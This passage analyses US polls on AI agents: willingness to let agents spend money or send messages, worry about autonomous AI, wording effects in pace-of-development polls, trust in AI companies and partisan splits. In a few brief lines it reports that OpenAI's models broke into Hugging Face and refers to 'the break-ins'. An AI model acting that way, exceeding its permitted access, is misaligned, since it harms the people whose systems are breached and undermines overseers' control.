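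The language-model texts used by Hou and colleagues included an edited version of OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1-preview, a model designed to reason through difficult problems. Both language-model groups read it, and in both, ratings of AI's impact on society rose by 0.13 points. The announcement may have contributed to this rise, but both groups also read two other articles. The experiment can only show that making the announcement sound more or less human-like had little effect.

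Experiments on agents might produce different results because agents act for their users. Reading that an agent "decides" which emails to send might draw more attention to the loss of control. It might also make people expect the agent to have a good assistant's common sense.

Hou and colleagues finished collecting their data in May 2026, two months before the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Reading that a model "decides" what to do may now remind people of a real attack.

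## What surveys say about AI agents, and how wording changes the answers

The experiments on wording dealt with AI in general or with chatbots, but pollsters have asked directly about agents. In 2026, pollsters asked Americans whether agents might harm people, how much human control over agents they wanted, and whether they would let an agent spend their money. Answers to questions that sound alike sometimes differ by 50 points.

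### What people count as an agent

Hardly any American adults think of agents first when they hear "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 of them to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Of these, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents, although the agent OpenClaw was already spreading fast.

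People also seem to use the word "agent" loosely. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. 68% said they used an "AI agent" at least once a week for a personal task. This is hard to believe if they meant systems like OpenClaw, since only about 34% of adults in Pew Research Center's survey used even a chatbot several times a week or more. Use has grown since Pew's survey, but many of SEON's respondents were probably counting chatbots or voice assistants.

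A poll about "agents" may partly measure what people think of ChatGPT. Questions that describe an action, such as paying for something or answering a message, are easier to interpret because they don't rely on the word "agent".

### Permission to spend money and send messages

Several surveys have asked whether people would let AI buy things for them.

| Survey | What people would accept | Share |
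|---|---|---|
| Croud | AI buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |
| YouGov, undated | AI making purchases for them ("very" or "somewhat" likely) | 42% |
| Visa | AI completing a purchase | 38% |
| Visa | AI spending money without limits | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | An agent spending any amount without final approval | about 20% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | An agent spending more than $25 without approval | 10% |

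The lowest figures come from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,000 Americans how much an agent could spend without their final approval. More than half (56%) wouldn't let an agent shop for them at all, and 24% would insist on approving every purchase, which leaves about 20% who would let it spend some money without approval. In the undated survey, YouGov asked how likely people were to let AI make purchases for them. Someone who planned to approve each purchase could still answer "very likely", so the 42% doesn't contradict the 20%.

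The 69% is harder to reconcile with the other results. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69% would let AI buy "something" without approving the individual transaction. That includes anyone who would allow only a monthly order of washing powder. Croud, a marketing agency, may prefer to find that shoppers are ready for AI, and SEON may prefer to find that they fear fraud. Both companies chose their questions, though neither motive shows that the figures are wrong.

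Comparing answers within one survey avoids many of these problems. Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents* reports that 58% of American consumers were comfortable with agents comparing prices, 55% with AI applying discounts, 38% with it completing a purchase, and 27% with it spending without limits. People were less comfortable when the AI took over more of the decision, which fits the rating studies' finding that control is important. But the possible loss also grew with each step, so the survey can't show that control alone made the difference.

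A general question about trust can give a very different impression from a question about a specific action. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes an Accenture survey in which 74% said they trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, yet only about one in ten would let an agent complete a transaction without their approval. People may trust an agent's advice on which laptop to buy without trusting it with their bank card. According to Bacudo, half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested.

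Younger people are usually more willing to let an agent buy things. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* cites a February survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 27% of Generation Z and 4% of Generation X said they would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval.

In late June, 28% of Americans told YouGov they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages, including replies, without human oversight. The same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. Both figures, reported in YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*, were among the highest for any task in the survey. 65% said they definitely wouldn't let AI fly a passenger plane unsupervised if they were on it.

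### Agents that act on their own

When a September Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose between two worries, 52% chose human misuse of AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. These figures don't measure how many people fear agents, because people who feared both could choose only one. The two answers can also overlap, because someone who feared that a criminal would tell an agent to empty bank accounts could give either one.

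Surveys find more worry about AI acting alone when they ask about it directly. According to CBS News, most Americans in September were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The concern about control doesn't seem to be only about mistakes. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, and only 3% on the AI alone. But some of the 81% may have reasonably thought that two readers would catch more errors than one, without being worried about control.

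In the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. "Human control" could mean anything from a law or an off switch to a person who approves every email. An agent's maker and its critics could both cite the result, because almost every company says its agents are under human control.

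People who oppose one use of AI also tend to oppose quite different uses. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,500 adults, those who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis. A general good or bad feeling about AI could explain this, as the affect heuristic predicts, but so could a consistent belief that AI makes too many mistakes.

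### Four polls on the pace of AI

Four polls conducted in less than three weeks in autumn 2026 asked Americans about the speed of AI development, and between 55% and 77% gave a cautious answer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the questions and results.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | The cautious answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop (12%) or slow down (43%) AI development | 55% |
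| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI in the U.S. is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is "advancing too quickly" | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop (30%) or slow down (47%) "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked the most similar questions. Both asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up. The 22-point gap between the polls is about five times the margin of error for their difference (4.3 points), so chance can't explain it. Most of the gap comes from the "stop" option, which 30% chose in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's.

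The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" could easily have this effect. It makes the stop temporary and gives a reason for it, and it may also suggest that nobody has evaluated the systems yet. Quinnipiac gave no reason, such as staying ahead of China, for keeping the current pace or moving faster. The subject also differed, with CBS asking about AI "research and development" as a whole and Quinnipiac only about "powerful" systems. Someone who wants AI to keep finding new medicines, but wants safety checks on the most advanced models, could choose "keep the current pace" in the CBS poll and "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll.

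In that case, the two polls asked about different policies, and framing would explain only part of the gap.

CBS and The Economist both used YouGov's online panel, so their polls differ less in method. But 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, while only 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down. This may be partly because The Economist's figure covers only registered voters and came two weeks later. People may also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down, perhaps because they would prefer schools and laws to catch up. The gap was similar across parties, at 14 points among Democrats, 16 among independents and 18 among Republicans.

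Offering "not sure" as an answer also changes the results. Fox News asked about AI's pace in January and Pew in February.

| Answer | Fox News | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 59% | 63% |
| About the right pace | 33% | 19% |
| Too slowly | 6% | 2% |
| Not sure or don't know | 1% | 16% |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. "About the right pace" and "not sure" add up to 34% in one poll and 35% in the other, so many people without a view probably choose the middle answer when "not sure" isn't offered. Leaving out people who gave no view would raise Pew's 63% to 75% but Fox's 59% only to 60%. An analyst could report a difference of 4 points or 15 points from the same data.

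How pollsters find and question people also matters. YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered for its panel and weights them to resemble the population. AP-NORC uses a panel built from a random sample of households and interviews people online or by phone, as Labow explains. For its May survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random phone numbers, and it probably used the same method in September. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they want powerful AI to speed up than to click that answer in private. They may also struggle to remember four long options read to them over the phone.

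A clean test of the wording would ask a random half of one sample Quinnipiac's question and the other half the same question without "until their safety can be evaluated". With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. None of the four pollsters seems to have run such a test. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that survey results on AI depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

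The share of people favoring caution can fall much further when slowing down is one of several measures they can choose. In late 2025, a large survey asked Americans to pick the three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. According to Anthropic (2026), 27% included slowing AI development for safety, while 47% included making AI companies legally liable for harm. Many people who would agree to a slowdown when asked about it alone may prefer other measures.

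### Do people who use AI fear it less?

Heavier users of AI usually expect less harm from it. The table shows results from the June–July survey in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Non-users hadn't used AI in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expected effect over ten years, or view | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
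|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

AI use is strongly linked to people's overall expectations of AI but hardly at all to their views on jobs, privacy or local data centres. One possible reason is that people who use a chatbot can tell whether it helps them learn, but not where their data goes or whether their employer will replace them. If so, using an AI agent might reassure people that it is useful without reassuring them about what it does with their passwords.

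Anthropic's survey found the opposite pattern on jobs, with 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Its groups and question differ from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's. In its February–March survey, Annenberg also asked whether people were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Among those who were working, 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users were worried, so there was no clear pattern.

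The link between use and fear also reverses across age groups. Only 15% of people under 30 hadn't used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those 65 or over. But 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, versus 30% of the older group. As with the rating studies, a pattern that holds between individuals may not hold between groups.

None of these surveys shows that using AI makes people less afraid. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, as with driverless taxis. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm listed. But nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early users of new technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks their outlook probably explains the difference.

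In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. Experience may have made daily users more willing, or people with no interest in handing over such tasks may never have started using AI.

Changes over time give some evidence that trying AI does not strongly reassure people. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in July 2026. If trying AI raised confidence in it among new users by 20 percentage points, national confidence should have risen by about 4 points (0.22 × 20). Instead, it barely changed, at 46%. Bad news may have cancelled out a rise, but 48% of daily users were still worried about AI, almost the same share as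 in the whole population.

The Rutgers survey also suggests that using AI makes people feel better informed about it than they are. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%. AI could therefore come to seem more familiar without people knowing any more about its dangers.

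*Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,800 participants that gives slightly better evidence about cause. People who were less familiar with generative AI saw greater risks in it. Seeing AI-generated political content made participants more sensitive to the risks, especially if they knew little about AI. However, the researchers varied what people saw, not how familiar they were with AI, so the experiment doesn't show that gaining experience with AI makes people less worried.

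Annenberg could check whether people who started using AI between its two 2026 surveys became less worried than people who didn't, because 1,241 respondents took part in both. A better test would give a randomly chosen group free access to an agent for several months.

### AI that people did not choose

Starr argued that people accept much larger risks when they choose them. The AI features that Microsoft builds into Windows would be a good test of this, especially if users can't remove them. But good surveys of public reactions to these features are hard to find. Angry posts online show that some people resent the features, but not how many do, or whether they find them dangerous or just annoying.

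The closest evidence on everyday products comes from search engines, which show AI summaries above the results unprompted. In February, 60% of adults told Pew Research Center that they read these summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Those who weren't sure may not have noticed that AI wrote the text. The figures show that people encounter AI they didn't request, but not how they feel about it.

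In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Comparing their views with those of colleagues who chose to use AI could separate the effect of using AI from the effect of liking it, provided the two groups did similar work.

People have much less say when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about them. Between 45% and 54% of Americans told the Rutgers researchers that AI shouldn't be used at all in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without supervision. By contrast, 68% used AI for personal purposes. This fits Starr's idea, but the two kinds of use differ in stakes as well as choice, since a bad parole decision does far more harm than a bad recipe.

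YouGov's June results suggest that choice may matter less than this contrast implies. In that survey, 28% said they would let AI negotiate a large purchase for them without oversight, and almost as many (25%) would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or other loan. However, the survey asked what people would be willing to "let" AI do, so even the loan question assumed their consent.

People may also support an agent that they don't want for themselves. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants about chatbots and robots that respond to people's needs, such as one that calls for help when an elderly parent falls. Participants were far more likely to be glad that such agents existed for others than to want one themselves. But the question specified others "who wanted to use it", and participants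 were told to assume that each agent did its job at least as well as an average person. The result shows tolerance for other people's choices, but it is weak evidence of how a client would view receiving messages from someone else's email agent without having agreed to it.

A direct test would be to describe the same Windows assistant in two ways, as a feature that stays off until the user turns it on and as one that nobody can turn off. Respondents would rate how risky the assistant is and, separately, say whether they would accept it, since Starr's claim was about acceptance.

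### Trust in AI companies

AI companies control much of how an agent looks and sounds, but few Americans trust them to decide how AI is developed and used. In the Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, only 15% did, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. YouGov carried out the survey, and Anthropic sponsored it and reported these results.

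The sponsor's interest in AI is a reason for caution, though less so for this result, which is unflattering to the sponsor. The sponsor's choice of questions is a greater concern. The survey found strong support for legal liability and safety rules, and Anthropic's article then mentions its own policy proposals. The very large sample reduces random sampling error to a margin of 0.6 points, but it can't correct for any difference between people who join YouGov's panel and people who don't.

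Other surveys also find little trust, but the figure depends on which answers count as trust. In September, 3% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 45% had none. In February, 8% told Pew Research Center that they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and another 25% had some. A writer could report that 8%, 15%, 24% or 33% of Americans trust AI companies, depending on the survey and on whether "some" trust counts.

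The distrust predates the break-ins. Pew's figures for confidence in companies had hardly changed since August 2024. Anthropic's survey also came before the Mythos announcement. In September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026).

Such low trust might make reassuring presentation less effective, because people may doubt a company that says its agent is safe. A cartoon mascot could avoid this suspicion, since it involves no claim to doubt. These surveys did not test either idea.

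### Parties and countries

Democrats and Republicans differ much more on some questions than on others.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should stop or slow down (CBS) | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Economist) | 82% | 59% | 23 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
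| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Worried about job losses (Anthropic) | 67% | 62% | 5 |

Democrats and Republicans largely agree about the harm AI might do and whether it needs strict rules. Labow also reports that similar shares of each party consider human control of AI an important government priority. The parties disagree most about how fast AI should develop and what the government has done so far. Those questions are partly about President Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown. A Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to say that a Republican administration has done too little.

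Partisans' views of AI can also change faster than their experience of it. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, according to Rutgers. Greater use of AI can't easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. In the nanotechnology experiment, people's values likewise affected how they responded to the same information.

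Nearly all these surveys cover only the United States, and views elsewhere can differ greatly. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Their review, from January 2025, predates OpenClaw and the break-ins and concentrates on North America and Europe. Translation is another problem, because the word for "agent" may suggest a helpful clerk in one language and a spy in another. The queues to install OpenClaw in Shenzhen fit the pattern of more positive views in China, as does the country's subsidy for businesses that used it.

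### Worry and priority

A question can make people think about a danger they wouldn't have mentioned themselves. For example, in the poll of registered voters from around the start of June, most of those who thought AI could end humanity didn't name it among their two most important issues. The eight in ten adults who want the government to keep AI under human control were rating that goal on its own, so they could call it extremely important without having to choose it over other goals. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

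Rankings and lists show more clearly how worries compare. Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms and asked them to mark the ones that concerned them personally. Only job losses (64%), people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%) worried a majority, so fewer than half were worried about AI "going rogue", although every harm on the list worried at least a quarter. In Quinnipiac's poll ten months later, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The break-ins may have contributed to the difference, but people are also more likely to express concern when a pollster asks about one danger than when they have to pick it from a long list.

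Even a list of possible worries can suggest answers to people. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) avoided this by recording 1,087 adults as they answered open questions about AI. Their answers can show which dangers people think of once AI is mentioned, but not how often they think about AI unprompted. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask what worries people most without mentioning AI, and count how many mention AI agents.
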